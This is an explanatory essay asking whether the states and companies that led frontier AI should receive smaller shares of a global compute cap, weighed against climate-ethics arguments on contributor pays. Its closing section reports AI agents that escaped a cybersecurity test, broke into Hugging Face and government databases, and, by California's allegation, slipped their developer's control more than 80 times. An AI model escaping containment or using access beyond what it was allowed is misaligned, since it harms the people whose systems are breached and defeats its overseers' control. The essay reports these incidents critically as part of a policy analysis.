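# Should those who created frontier AI risk get smaller shares of a global compute cap?

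## What would a compute cap divide, and why ask who created the risk?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that developers may use to build or run advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers who fear a catastrophe have proposed such caps to slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building them. No international cap is in force. If states agreed on one, some designs would give them a fixed amount of computing power to divide, and how they divided it would determine which countries and companies could keep building, and how fast. One possible rule gives smaller shares to the states and companies that led frontier development, on the grounds that they created the danger. The idea behind this rule is known in environmental law as "polluter pays", and climate ethicists have developed it at length.

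### Compute and who holds it

"Compute" is short for the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Training is the calculation that turns data into a working model, and inference is running that model for users. Analysts measure a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic) and a stock of hardware in chips, which they convert to a standard type because chips differ so much in speed. The usual standard is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of eight-bit operations per second by the H100's. The result leaves out memory and software, which matter a good deal in practice. The number of operations a stock of chips can perform depends on how long it runs. An H100 performs at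 most about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, so a thousand of them at half speed would perform 10^24 operations in about twelve days.

Proposals for a cap come mostly from people who worry about losing control of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that companies are on course to build systems far better than humans at every cognitive task before anyone knows how to make them safe, and that human extinction is a plausible result. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is at the pessimistic end of the field, but milder versions of the worry are common. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

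AI progress depends on data and algorithms as well as chips, but data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern because chips are physical objects and their supply chain has very few firms. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same number of operations, however, so a limit that holds back dangerous systems today may not do so in five years. Scher and colleagues accept this and would restrict some AI research as well.

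Stanford HAI puts the world's stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so went to all other countries combined.

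China's share of the world's AI compute depends on how it is counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts smuggled compute at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is perhaps a third of everything China had. Chinese developers also rent chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk included this remote access and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods, which would be a sixth of the Stanford total if both figures describe roughly the same date. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has since estimated 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"). China therefore holds about a twentieth, a tenth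 or a sixth of the world's compute, depending on whether one counts by owner, location or user. A treaty that divided compute would have to pick one of these measures before negotiators could debate fair shares.

The American figure does not show who builds frontier AI, and neither does chip ownership. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable models and rely heavily on hardware that other firms own. Epoch AI also points out that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the top laboratories. A cut in the American share would therefore affect many users who had no part in frontier development, unless the rules targeted the leading developers, the companies that train frontier systems.

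A country's stock of chips also doesn't show how close it is to the frontier. The think tank cited in ServerNews estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much training compute as China, but that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six and a half months.

These numbers change quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The American share of new supply rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch data reported in an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. If a cap gave each party a share in proportion to the compute it already held (an approach called grandfathering), the date of the count would be worth a great deal of money, and anyone who expected the treaty would have a reason to buy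 chips before that date.

### A ceiling on each training run

The simplest limit is a uniform ceiling on the size of any single training run, which leaves nothing to divide. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To prevent secret training, the coalition would track chip production and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. That limit fits the ceiling, because 16 H100s running at half speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

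The draft's ceiling is low enough to forbid new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took around 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took around 5 × 10^24. The ceiling applies to everybody, and one company's run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP doesn't reduce the compute another may use, so nobody has a quota to defend.

Who created the risk matters little to a rule like this. States could in principle set a lower ceiling for the countries that led the race, but that would make no sense as a safety measure, since a dangerous training run is equally dangerous wherever it happens. Even an identical ceiling burdens countries unequally, though. A country with no company near 10^24 FLOP gives up only the possibility of larger training runs in the future. The United States gives up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own plan.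 Much of the burden therefore already falls on the leaders, and anyone who wants to increase their share should first take that into account.

### A cap on the total

An aggregate cap limits the total compute in the world. Once states set one, they have to decide how much of that total each party gets, which is its share. A share usually takes the legal form of a permit, a right to hold or use a stated amount of compute. The holder may sell the permit if the rules allow.

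AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) includes such a cap in a long scenario. The project, a small group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, describes how they do this. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and find the existing ones (the group estimates they could locate 98.5%). They then move the chips to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors may inspect.

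The cap takes effect as AI and robots begin to transform the economy. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau reports that the world limits how fast new compute and robots enter service, and governments auction permits for the scarce capacity. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast on the plan, describe a cap-and-trade scheme that limits compute growth to one doubling a year. The money goes to citizens as a dividend.

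Accounts of the plan suggest that countries would split the total through common limits and bargaining. A contributor to the plan, writing at Astral Codex Ten, describes a ceiling on capabilities that the United States and China raise together, at the same rate, with the resulting systems open to users everywhere. Other countries join later with almost no vote and, in return for following the rules, get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and part of the wealth it produces. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, lists worldwide caps that differ by type of use: 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of what users type, and 100 billion for services without that privacy.

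The same essay criticizes the plan for including almost nothing on how nations would settle a disagreement. It quotes a passage in which the two presidents bargain and threaten over a risky training method, and another in which practices become illegal everywhere once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers them unsafe. A reply from the authors' side, printed below the essay, largely accepts this description. According to the reply, the team debated how much structure to impose, decided on little, and would welcome a better design.

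The complaint is about banned practices, but it applies at least as strongly to shares. An auction does not remove the problem. If each government sells permits to its own companies, someone must first decide how many permits each government gets. If there is one auction for the whole world, the richest bidders get most of the compute, and the dispute is then over who receives the proceeds. If shares depend on political influence, the countries with the most chips will probably get the largest ones, which is the opposite of giving smaller shares to those who created the risk.

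The plan's cap of 100 billion H100-equivalents is nearly 6,000 times the present world stock. It would ration growth without taking chips away from anyone, so a country with a smaller share could still have more compute. For example, if the world total doubled under a cap while the American share fell from 72% to 50%, the United States would hold about 39% more compute than before.

One commenter in the online discussion of *AI 2040* preferred a tighter cap, which would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let research on algorithms continue. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. Shares would matter far more under such a cap, because one party could get more compute only if another got less.

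### The argument from responsibility

Many grounds could justify giving one party more of a capped total than another. Three come from the debate over who should pay for climate change.

- The contributor-pays principle holds that those who caused a problem should bear its costs in proportion to their contribution.
- The beneficiary-pays principle holds that those who gained from the activity that caused a problem should bear its costs in proportion to their gain.
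- The ability-to-pay principle holds that those with the most resources should bear the costs, whoever caused the problem.

Writers on compute markets have borrowed mechanisms from climate policy, but they tend to give practical reasons for doing so. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) takes the European Union's carbon market as its model and suggests that permit auctions could pay for AI infrastructure and audit capacity in emerging economies. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) want to reward efficiency, and they object that the present race prices out academics and smaller companies and uses too much energy. Neither argument requires blaming anyone for the risk of catastrophe.

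The case for smaller shares on grounds of blame needs more than this. Adapted from climate ethics to compute, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The states and companies that led frontier AI development created the risk that the cap addresses.
2. Those who create a risk should bear the cost of reducing it, in proportion to their contribution.
3. A smaller share of the capped compute is a fitting way to bear that cost.
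4. Therefore the leading states and companies should get smaller shares.

The argument is valid, or close to it, so an opponent has to reject a premise. Whether the leaders created the risk depends partly on who built what and what they knew at the time, and partly on what "created" means when most of the harm has not happened yet. The claim that creators of risk should make amends is a moral principle, which people can dispute without knowing anything about AI. The claim that a smaller share of compute is a fitting way to make amends is easy to overlook, but the argument depends heavily on it. Someone who thinks the leaders are to blame and owe the world something may still want them to pay in money and keep their chips.

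The conclusion also doesn't say what the shares should be smaller than. Any deduction starts from a baseline, the division that would apply if nobody were to blame. If the baseline is present holdings, a deduction of one tenth takes the United States from 72% of the total to about 65%, still far ahead of everyone else. If the baseline is an equal amount for every person on Earth, the United States starts at about 4%, its share of the world's population, and the same deduction brings it to a little under 4%. Nearly all of the fall from 72% in that case comes from the choice of baseline. Someone who wants the American share to fall a long way could therefore argue for equal shares per person without appealing to blame.

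## Why do climate ethicists say that those who caused a problem should pay for it?

The argument for giving the leaders smaller shares rests on the moral premise that those who create a risk should bear the burden of reducing it. Philosophers and economists have debated this premise in relation to greenhouse gases since the early 1990s. Rich countries emitted most of the carbon dioxide that industry has added to the air, and scientists expect the warming to hurt poor countries more. Under the contributor-pays principle, those who caused the warming should pay for mitigation, which means emitting less, and for adaptation, which means protecting people from the warming that mitigation can no longer prevent.

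### Messes, repairs and fair shares

Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), bases his case on a rule that parents all over the world teach their children, that they should clean up their own mess. The rule discourages people from making messes that cost more to clean up than they were worth. It is also fair, because someone who enjoys the benefit of an activity and leaves the cost to others has made himself better off at their expense, without their consent. Shue concludes that those left worse off may demand that the person who gained carry extra burdens in future, at least large enough to cancel the advantage. This goes further than the polluter-pays rule that the OECD, an organisation of rich countries, adopted in 1974. On Shue's reading, that rule only makes firms include the cost of future pollution in their prices, so it doesn't cover past pollution.

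A closely related idea is that whoever does damage should repair it. Neumayer (2000), in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, points out that warming results from gases that have accumulated over a long time. Counting only this year's emissions would therefore ignore most of the cause. He adds that in the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, states accepted that their right to exploit their own resources does not extend to damaging the environment of other states.

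Making someone repair damage normally requires showing that they caused it, which is hard with climate change because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. The political philosopher Simon Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, answers that emitters can pay for the total damage as a group, each in proportion to their emissions. The total is also uncertain, but Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, replies that anyone who wants to prevent warming has to know which activities cause it and by how much, whichever principle they use to share the cost. He admits that this reply doesn't work for adaptation. Charging the rich for a sea wall only requires knowing who is rich, whereas the contributor-pays principle requires knowing how much of the sea-level rise each party caused.

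Neumayer's other argument is about fair shares of a limited resource. The oceans, forests and atmosphere can take up only so much carbon dioxide, and nobody made or owns this capacity. Neumayer infers that every person has an equal claim to it, wherever and whenever they live, and that countries which took more than an equal share used up part of other people's shares.

This argument requires only a record of how much each party used and a view of how much each was due. Unlike the argument for repair, it does not require proof of damage or a finding of fault. It also leads naturally to smaller quotas, because a party that used more than its due owes some of the same resource that states are dividing.

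The weak point is the assumption about each party's fair share. Caney objects that nobody can say who took too much without first defining a fair amount, which the contributor-pays principle does not do. Neumayer assumes equal amounts per person, while Caney thinks the poor should have more. They would calculate different debts from the same emissions record, so the choice of baseline matters as much in the climate debate as it does for compute.

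### How past emissions reduce a future share

Suppose the world consists of two countries with equal populations and can safely emit 1,000 units of carbon in total. Country A has emitted 600 units and country B 100, so 300 remain. An equal division of the whole budget would have given each country 500. A is therefore 100 units in debt, and B is owed 400.

Since only 300 units remain, B gets all of them, and A owes it something else, probably money, for the other 100 it is owed. Neumayer compares this rule with two alternatives, and they give very different results in the example.

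| Rule for dividing the remaining 300 units | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past emissions (grandfathering) | 257 | 43 |
| Equal per person, ignoring the past | 150 | 150 |
| Equal per person, counting the past | 0, and owes 100 | 300, and is owed 100 |

A debtor can still get a share of what remains. If A had emitted 400 units instead of 600, 500 would remain, and A would get 100 of them and B 400.

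Neumayer reaches the same answer by a slightly different route, which works even if nobody has fixed a budget for all time. He defines a country's historical emission debt as

debt = sum over past years of (the country's emissions − its share of world population × world emissions).

The two countries have emitted 700 units in total, so an equal share is 350 each. A's debt is 600 − 350 = 250, and B's is 100 − 350 = −250, which makes B a creditor. Each country then gets an equal share of future emissions minus its debt, which is 150 − 250 = −100 for A and 150 + 250 = 400 for B. Because its allocation is negative, A would have to buy permits from B before it could emit anything.

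The real calculation is more complicated because Neumayer counts only the gas still in the atmosphere. Natural processes gradually remove that gas, so a country's debt shrinks while it waits. He would let countries settle their debts in yearly instalments, and he notes that debtors would want a long period with most of the debt settled near the end, while creditors would want the opposite. States would also have to agree on a starting year for the count.

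It is unclear how much difference counting past emissions would make in practice. According to figures that Neumayer cites, developed countries had about 21% of the world's population, emitted 73.6% of its carbon dioxide in 1987, and caused 85.9% of the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1800. Equal shares per person would already cut their allocation from about 74% to 21%, without counting past emissions. Neumayer replies that the past will matter more over time. He expects yearly emissions to grow faster in developing countries than in developed ones, so the developed countries' share of yearly emissions will fall sooner than their share of the accumulated total.

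Blomfield (2016) criticises the whole idea of an emission debt. She thinks the injustice is broader and concerns who has controlled and had access to the world's natural resources, and that it will be harder to measure and repair. If she is right, even a precise figure for carbon may not measure that injustice.

### Emitters who did not know

For most of the industrial era, people who burned coal did not know they were changing the climate. The chemist Svante Arrhenius published a warning in 1896, but Neumayer accepts that the public and politicians became aware of the problem only in the mid-1980s. Others put the date at 1990, when the United Nations' panel of climate scientists issued its first report. Critics say it is unfair to charge people for harm they could not have foreseen.

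Ignoring emissions before a cut-off date can greatly change each state's share. Suppose that A emitted 400 of its 600 units before the date, that B emitted all of its 100 afterwards, and that states agree not to count those 400. That leaves 600 units to account for, or 300 each. A has used 200 of its 300 and B 100, so B gets 200 of the remaining units and A gets 100, whereas A would owe 100 if all its emissions counted.

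Shue replies that critics confuse punishment with responsibility. It would be wrong to fine the factory owners of 1850, but people often have to repair damage they did not intend. Otherwise, he argues, someone else has to do it. A person who says "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" is treating the other person as a servant.

Caney thinks this is too hard on the person who pays. He imagines someone who steps on a spot on the ground and, with no way of knowing it, harms people on the other side of the world. Making that person pay for all the harm seems unfair, but much less so if they gained something by stepping there. So in 2010 Caney proposed that people who were excusably ignorant should pay for the harm they did, but only up to the amount they gained. Suppose a factory did $100,000 of damage and its owner made $30,000 from the activity that caused it. An owner who knew of the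 danger would owe $100,000, and one who could not have known would owe $30,000. Caney does not say who would pay the other $70,000.

The political theorist Ross Mittiga (2019), in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, objects that Caney's approach abandons the original principle for beneficiary-pays. The objection seems only half right, because Caney still charges only those who did the harm and uses their gain to limit how much they owe.

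Another reply is that emitters did not stop when they learned of the harm. Shue notes that the industrial states' contribution continued unabated long after they could no longer plead ignorance. Caney cites figures showing that carbon dioxide emissions grew by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004, compared with 1.1% a year in the 1990s. This makes it quite likely that earlier generations would also have kept emitting if they had known. But Caney would not make them pay for that reason, because they never had the chance to make the right choice. He thinks people who had reason to suspect a danger, but were not sure of it, should probably pay something, though less than people who knew. He finds no obvious way to say how much less.

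Ignorance is a weaker objection to the argument from fair shares. Someone who eats most of a shared cake, honestly believing there is another in the kitchen, has done nothing wrong, but he still can't expect half of what is left. Neumayer makes essentially this point when he says that historical accountability has nothing to do with blame. Caney isn't persuaded, because nobody in the nineteenth century could have known that there was a quota, let alone how large it was. Economies grew up on the assumption that emissions were unlimited, and their citizens cannot simply stop emitting now.

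### Emitters who have died

Past emitters who have died cannot pay for the harm they caused. This problem is smaller than it sounds, because about half of the carbon released from fossil fuels and cement between 1751 and the late 2000s was released after the mid-1970s, according to data in Caney's later article. Counting only emissions since 1990 reduces the problem further but doesn't remove it. As Mittiga observes, some of the adults of 1990 have since died, and many of today's adults were children then or not yet born.

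Shue answers that people alive today are connected to the generations before them. He says that a child born in Belgium in 1975 had better medical care, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh that year, largely because earlier Belgians industrialised. Neumayer similarly says that people in rich countries readily accept the benefits of past emissions and should accept the costs too.

This answer faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem, which Caney takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Who gets born depends on exactly when their parents conceive them. Industrialisation changed where people lived, whom they met and when they had children, so without it nearly everyone now alive in Belgium would never have existed. But saying that someone has benefited from industrialisation normally means that they are better off than they would have been without it, and that comparison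 is hard to make for people who would not have existed.

One response to the non-identity problem is to treat countries, rather than individuals, as the polluters and beneficiaries. Britain would have existed without its factories but would have been poorer, so it did gain from them. Britain also produced the emissions, so the original polluter still exists and can be charged. Caney accepts that this avoids the problem, but he objects that the cost falls on individual Britons who had no say in industrialization. He gives the example of two families, one of which sent a son to Eton several generations ago while the other sent its son to an ordinary school. Nobody thinks that the first family's descendant should now get a worse education to compensate. Likewise, if two countries are equally rich today but only one has a history of high emissions, charging that country would leave its citizens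 with less than their contemporaries elsewhere.

The Eton example is less convincing than it appears because states, unlike families, take on obligations that bind later members. Taxpayers repay bonds that their governments issued before they were born, and few object. Neumayer gives the starker example of young Germans, most of whom seem to accept that Germany is accountable for Nazi crimes even though none of them deserves blame. He does not suggest that emitting carbon is comparably wicked, only that a people can be accountable for its past without being guilty of it. But a government that issues a bond knows it is creating an obligation, and the governments of 1850 did not know that carbon emissions could create one. The objection about dead emitters therefore depends largely on the objection about ignorance.

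States also change. Mittiga asks whether a government that came to power in a revolution should answer for the regime it overthrew, and whether emissions in Ghana before independence in 1957 belong to Ghana or to Britain. Neumayer would charge each state for past emissions from its present territory. This gives a clear figure, but it would charge Ghana for decisions that Britain made.

### Emissions of the poor, and why Caney adds a second principle

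Some people emit greenhouse gases to eat, keep warm or escape from poverty. If everyone had to pay in proportion to their emissions, some poor people would become poorer. By 2006, China had overtaken the United States in total carbon dioxide emissions. But Caney points out that China emitted 4.7 tonnes per person that year, compared with 19.3 in the United States, and that the average Chinese person was much poorer.

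Shue deals with this by adding a guaranteed minimum. He argues that when the world has plenty for everyone, it is unfair to ask people who lack the essentials of a decent life to sacrifice for a common effort. Caney builds a similar exception into the principle itself, so people pay for the warming they caused only if that leaves them a decent standard of living. The exception covers only present poverty. In 2005 Caney imagined a poor country that pollutes heavily and then becomes rich for unrelated reasons. He thought it should pay for its pollution once it could afford to.

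Mittiga accepts the protection but not the idea that poor countries have a right to emit. He argues that people have a claim to a decent life, and that renewable energy increasingly lets them have one without fossil fuels. He would hold poor states to their climate duties and require wealthy states to ensure that the cost pushes no one below a decent standard of living. The poor end up in much the same position either way, provided that wealthy states pay.

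By 2010 Caney had settled on three limits to the contributor-pays principle. It cannot cover the emissions of people who are dead, it should not cover emissions that the poor need, and it cannot cover warming that humans did not cause. In 2001 the United Nations climate panel attributed most of the warming of the previous fifty years to human activity, which left open the possibility that some of it was natural. A family that loses its house to the sea needs the same help whatever the cause, but no one can be charged as a contributor to natural warming.

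Mittiga replies that the natural part of the problem would hardly worry anyone if people had not made the problem so much worse, so emitters should answer for all of it. That may be sensible policy, but emitters would then pay for more than they caused, and the principle was supposed to make them pay in proportion to what they caused.

Caney calls the costs that fall outside these limits the Remainder. He assigns them to the wealthy under a version of the ability-to-pay principle, with more going to those whose wealth has unjust origins. He supplements the contributor-pays principle in this way because otherwise the victims would bear the Remainder, and they did not cause the problem either.

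Caney also applies his view to carbon quotas. He would give smaller quotas to people who emitted too much, but only if they did so in the recent past. He would also give the poor more than an equal share, and the rich less than an equal share regardless of their own past emissions, because the rich have to cover the Remainder. He gives no formula for combining these three adjustments.

### Should the factory or its customers count as the emitter?

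Charging contributors requires knowing who they are. Caney lists individuals, companies, states and international institutions as candidates and expects the full answer to include several of them. Most writers use states, partly because treaties do, and count the emissions from each state's territory. Emissions from a factory in China that makes clothes for Norway therefore count toward China's total.

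Mittiga would add those emissions to Norway's total instead. He cites an estimate that 23% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2004 came from making goods consumed in another country. In the example of the two countries, suppose half of B's 100 units went into goods for A. A's use of the budget rises to 650 and B's falls to 50. A is now 150 units in debt instead of 100, and B is owed 450.

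He argues that the customers should pay because factories run to satisfy them, and their preference for the cheapest goods pushes manufacturers towards dirty methods. He adds that the rich importing states designed the trade system that lets companies move production abroad. A tariff based on the carbon in imports would also stop factories from avoiding a domestic emissions tax by moving abroad and shipping their goods back.

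One objection to assigning emissions to consumers is that manufacturers choose how to make things. They can adopt cleaner methods, advertise them and lobby for rules that bind their competitors too. Mittiga grants that producers bear some responsibility and that the ideal method would divide it between them and their customers, but he considers this unworkable. He therefore chooses between methods mainly on fairness, effectiveness and cost. He argues that counting emissions by consumption does well on fairness because it makes the rich pay. In 2013, the 25 countries with the highest consumption emissions per person had about 11% of the world's population and about 33% of its emissions, and all but one were in the World Bank's highest income group.

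This is a reasonable way to design a tax, but it weakens the argument that people should pay because they contributed to the problem. If we choose a method of counting because it charges the rich, we are really charging them for being rich. Mittiga also ignores the past and would charge states for each year's consumption. His proposal therefore avoids the objections that past emitters didn't know about the harm and that many of them are dead, but it also gives up the claim that anyone owes a debt.

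### What states have agreed to

In the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, states agreed to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every state has duties, but those duties differ. The difference may depend on what a state has done or on what it is able to do, and the convention does not rank these grounds or attach numbers to them. In the Rio Declaration of the same year, developed countries similarly acknowledge a responsibility based on both the pressure their societies place on the environment and the money and technology they have. Caney finds both of his principles in this wording, but he objects that people usually read it as holding states responsible for what earlier generations did, with no allowance for ignorance.

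The vagueness made agreement possible, and governments have since used it to defend opposing positions. Mittiga reports that India defended modest targets by arguing that Indians had contributed little to the problem and needed to grow. The United States Senate cited unfairness as a reason for rejecting the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and President Trump cited it again in 2017 as a reason for leaving the Paris Agreement.

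States have been more willing to acknowledge their past emissions than to accept that they owe anything for them. Neumayer notes that the convention's preamble attributes the largest share of past and current emissions to developed countries. The Kyoto Protocol required those countries to cut their emissions by an average of 5.2% from 1990 levels and set no limits for developing ones. These cuts could be a first step towards making up for unequal past emissions, but developed countries did not promise to equalize emissions per person or to compensate others for having emitted more than an equal share. During the Kyoto negotiations, Brazil proposed that countries that had emitted more should bear more of the burden. The proposal went to a technical committee, and Caney thought in 2010 that it was unlikely ever to take effect.

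Money explains a good deal of this. Neumayer cites a study that estimated the cost to developed countries of cutting world emissions by 16.5% by 2020. Allocating permits in proportion to existing emissions would cost them $119 billion in 1990 dollars. Allocating equal permits per person would cost them $914 billion, nearly eight times as much, mostly because rich countries would have to buy permits from poor ones. Charging for past emissions would raise the cost further. Alexander Zahar, who is sceptical of the moral claim, says in *"Historical Responsibility" for Climate Change in Historical Perspective* that the dispute over it has hamstrung the negotiations.

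When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they stated that its article on loss and damage gives no basis for liability or compensation. In 2022 they agreed to set up a fund for countries that suffer such losses, but contributions are voluntary. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state which breaches its climate obligations may owe reparation. The opinion is not binding, and a state may have emitted a great deal without breaking any rule that applied at the time.

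## Did the leading developers and their states create the risk in a way that makes them liable?

Climate ethicists have trouble holding past emitters liable because there were so many of them, a lot of them are dead, and most had no idea they were doing harm. These difficulties are much smaller for frontier AI, but two others are larger: most of the harm a compute cap would guard against has not happened, and it would come mainly from systems nobody has trained yet.

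### Contributors who are few and still exist

Only a handful of companies, most of them young, have trained frontier AI systems, whereas billions of people have burned fossil fuels over more than two centuries. DeepMind, now part of Google, was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Co-founders Sam Altman and Dario Amodei still run OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively.

Holding these companies liable would therefore not penalize anyone's descendants. Their shareholders do change, and there may soon be many more of them, since Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has filed draft papers for a stock market listing. New shareholders had no part in what the company did earlier. But people who buy into a company normally take on its existing liabilities, and they can offer a lower price if they expect regulators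 to cut its compute.

### What the developers knew

Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks by 2016 and wondered whether to work in the field at all. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, Elon Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he founded a competing company, xAI, the same year. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' obligations under international law, that there was no pause.

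Amodei went further in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that building AI too fast is "reckless" and that companies must slow down. Altman agreed and said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026). Musk answered, "Dario is right."

None of them has said that founding his company was wrong, and Amodei argues that Anthropic makes the world safer. But unlike the factory owners of 1850, the leading developers can't plead ignorance.

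The leading developers and their states could still plead uncertainty. Druzin and his co-authors report that there is no scientific consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, and that most experts who warn of one do not call it probable. Caney would place a smaller burden on people who merely suspected a danger than on people who knew of it. That makes sense when someone is accused of causing a harm, but less sense when they are accused of creating a risk, because a person who suspects a danger already knows that he is taking a risk. A driver shouldn't overtake on a blind bend because he doesn't know whether a car is coming.

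Some early work should be excused, since the academics who developed neural networks in the 1980s had little reason to expect a race to build superhuman systems. States could excuse work done before a cut-off date, as some writers propose for carbon, and the choice of date would matter much less for AI than for carbon. At the growth rate that Stanford HAI reports, 3.3 times a year, the world's stock of AI compute multiplies by about 36 in three years, so a rule that ignored compute more than three years old would excuse only about 3% of the stock.

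Amodei also says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He may be right about that research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors, which didn't require better models.

### Whether a risk can create a debt

Past emissions have already warmed the planet, but the AI catastrophe that people fear may never happen. Courts usually order compensation after someone has suffered a loss. If a man speeds past a school and hits nobody, the police may fine him, but the children can't claim damages.

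In *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995), the legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that a risk is in itself a harm. On this view, people who are exposed to a danger but unharmed have no loss to compensate. There is also a practical objection. Everyone who drives a car or lights a stove puts others at some risk, and if each of these acts created a debt, everyone would owe something to nearly everyone else.

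Other philosophers think that exposure to danger is a loss even when the danger passes. Claire Finkelstein, in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), argues that people have an interest in avoiding such exposure, and that anyone who exposes them damages that interest. A lottery ticket is worth something before the draw even if it loses, and by the same reasoning a risk makes a person worse off before anyone knows the outcome. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), describes the loss as one of freedom. Someone who hides a trap in a field takes away a safe way across it, whether or not anybody steps on the trap.

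A good answer to the objection about cars and stoves draws on George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). Fletcher was writing about accidents that had already happened, and he thought victims should be compensated if the other party had exposed them to much more danger than they had posed to that party. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so their claims roughly cancel. A farmer in Malawi poses no danger to OpenAI comparable to the risk of extinction, and she can't avoid that risk by refusing to use ChatGPT.

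It may not be necessary to settle whether a risk is a harm, because a compute cap is a precaution, not compensation for having been in danger. The question is who should bear the burden of that precaution. Someone who keeps explosives in a garage should pay to make them safe, even if the neighbours cannot claim damages before anything explodes. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, argues similarly in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

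Treating the debt as the cost of a precaution also makes it smaller. Suppose a company's work creates a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and $30 billion spent on precautions would remove the danger. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the precautions are worth buying. The company would owe $30 billion, not $10 trillion for a disaster that has not occurred. Collecting the money beforehand matters even more if the disaster is extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation afterwards.

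The owner of the explosives, however, pays because they are still in his garage. If he had got rid of them ten years ago and a neighbour had since begun to store some, it would be odd to make him pay for the neighbour's. Likewise, the leading developers are liable for part of the burden of a cap only if their past work adds to the danger that remains.

### Harms that have already happened

A few harms have already happened, though they are small compared with the feared catastrophe. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack exposed some private data. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI said the attack did not affect customers' data or the service. Amodei notes that no one was hurt and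 calls the economic damage minimal.

OpenAI described the agents' behaviour as unintended. It also admitted that some early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner, according to OhmyNews' *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI* ("A hacker that neither eats nor sleeps, an AI that finds and attacks weaknesses alone").

In addition to the Hugging Face incident, California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases. The Australian government was among the victims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are self-reported cases rather than confirmed attacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

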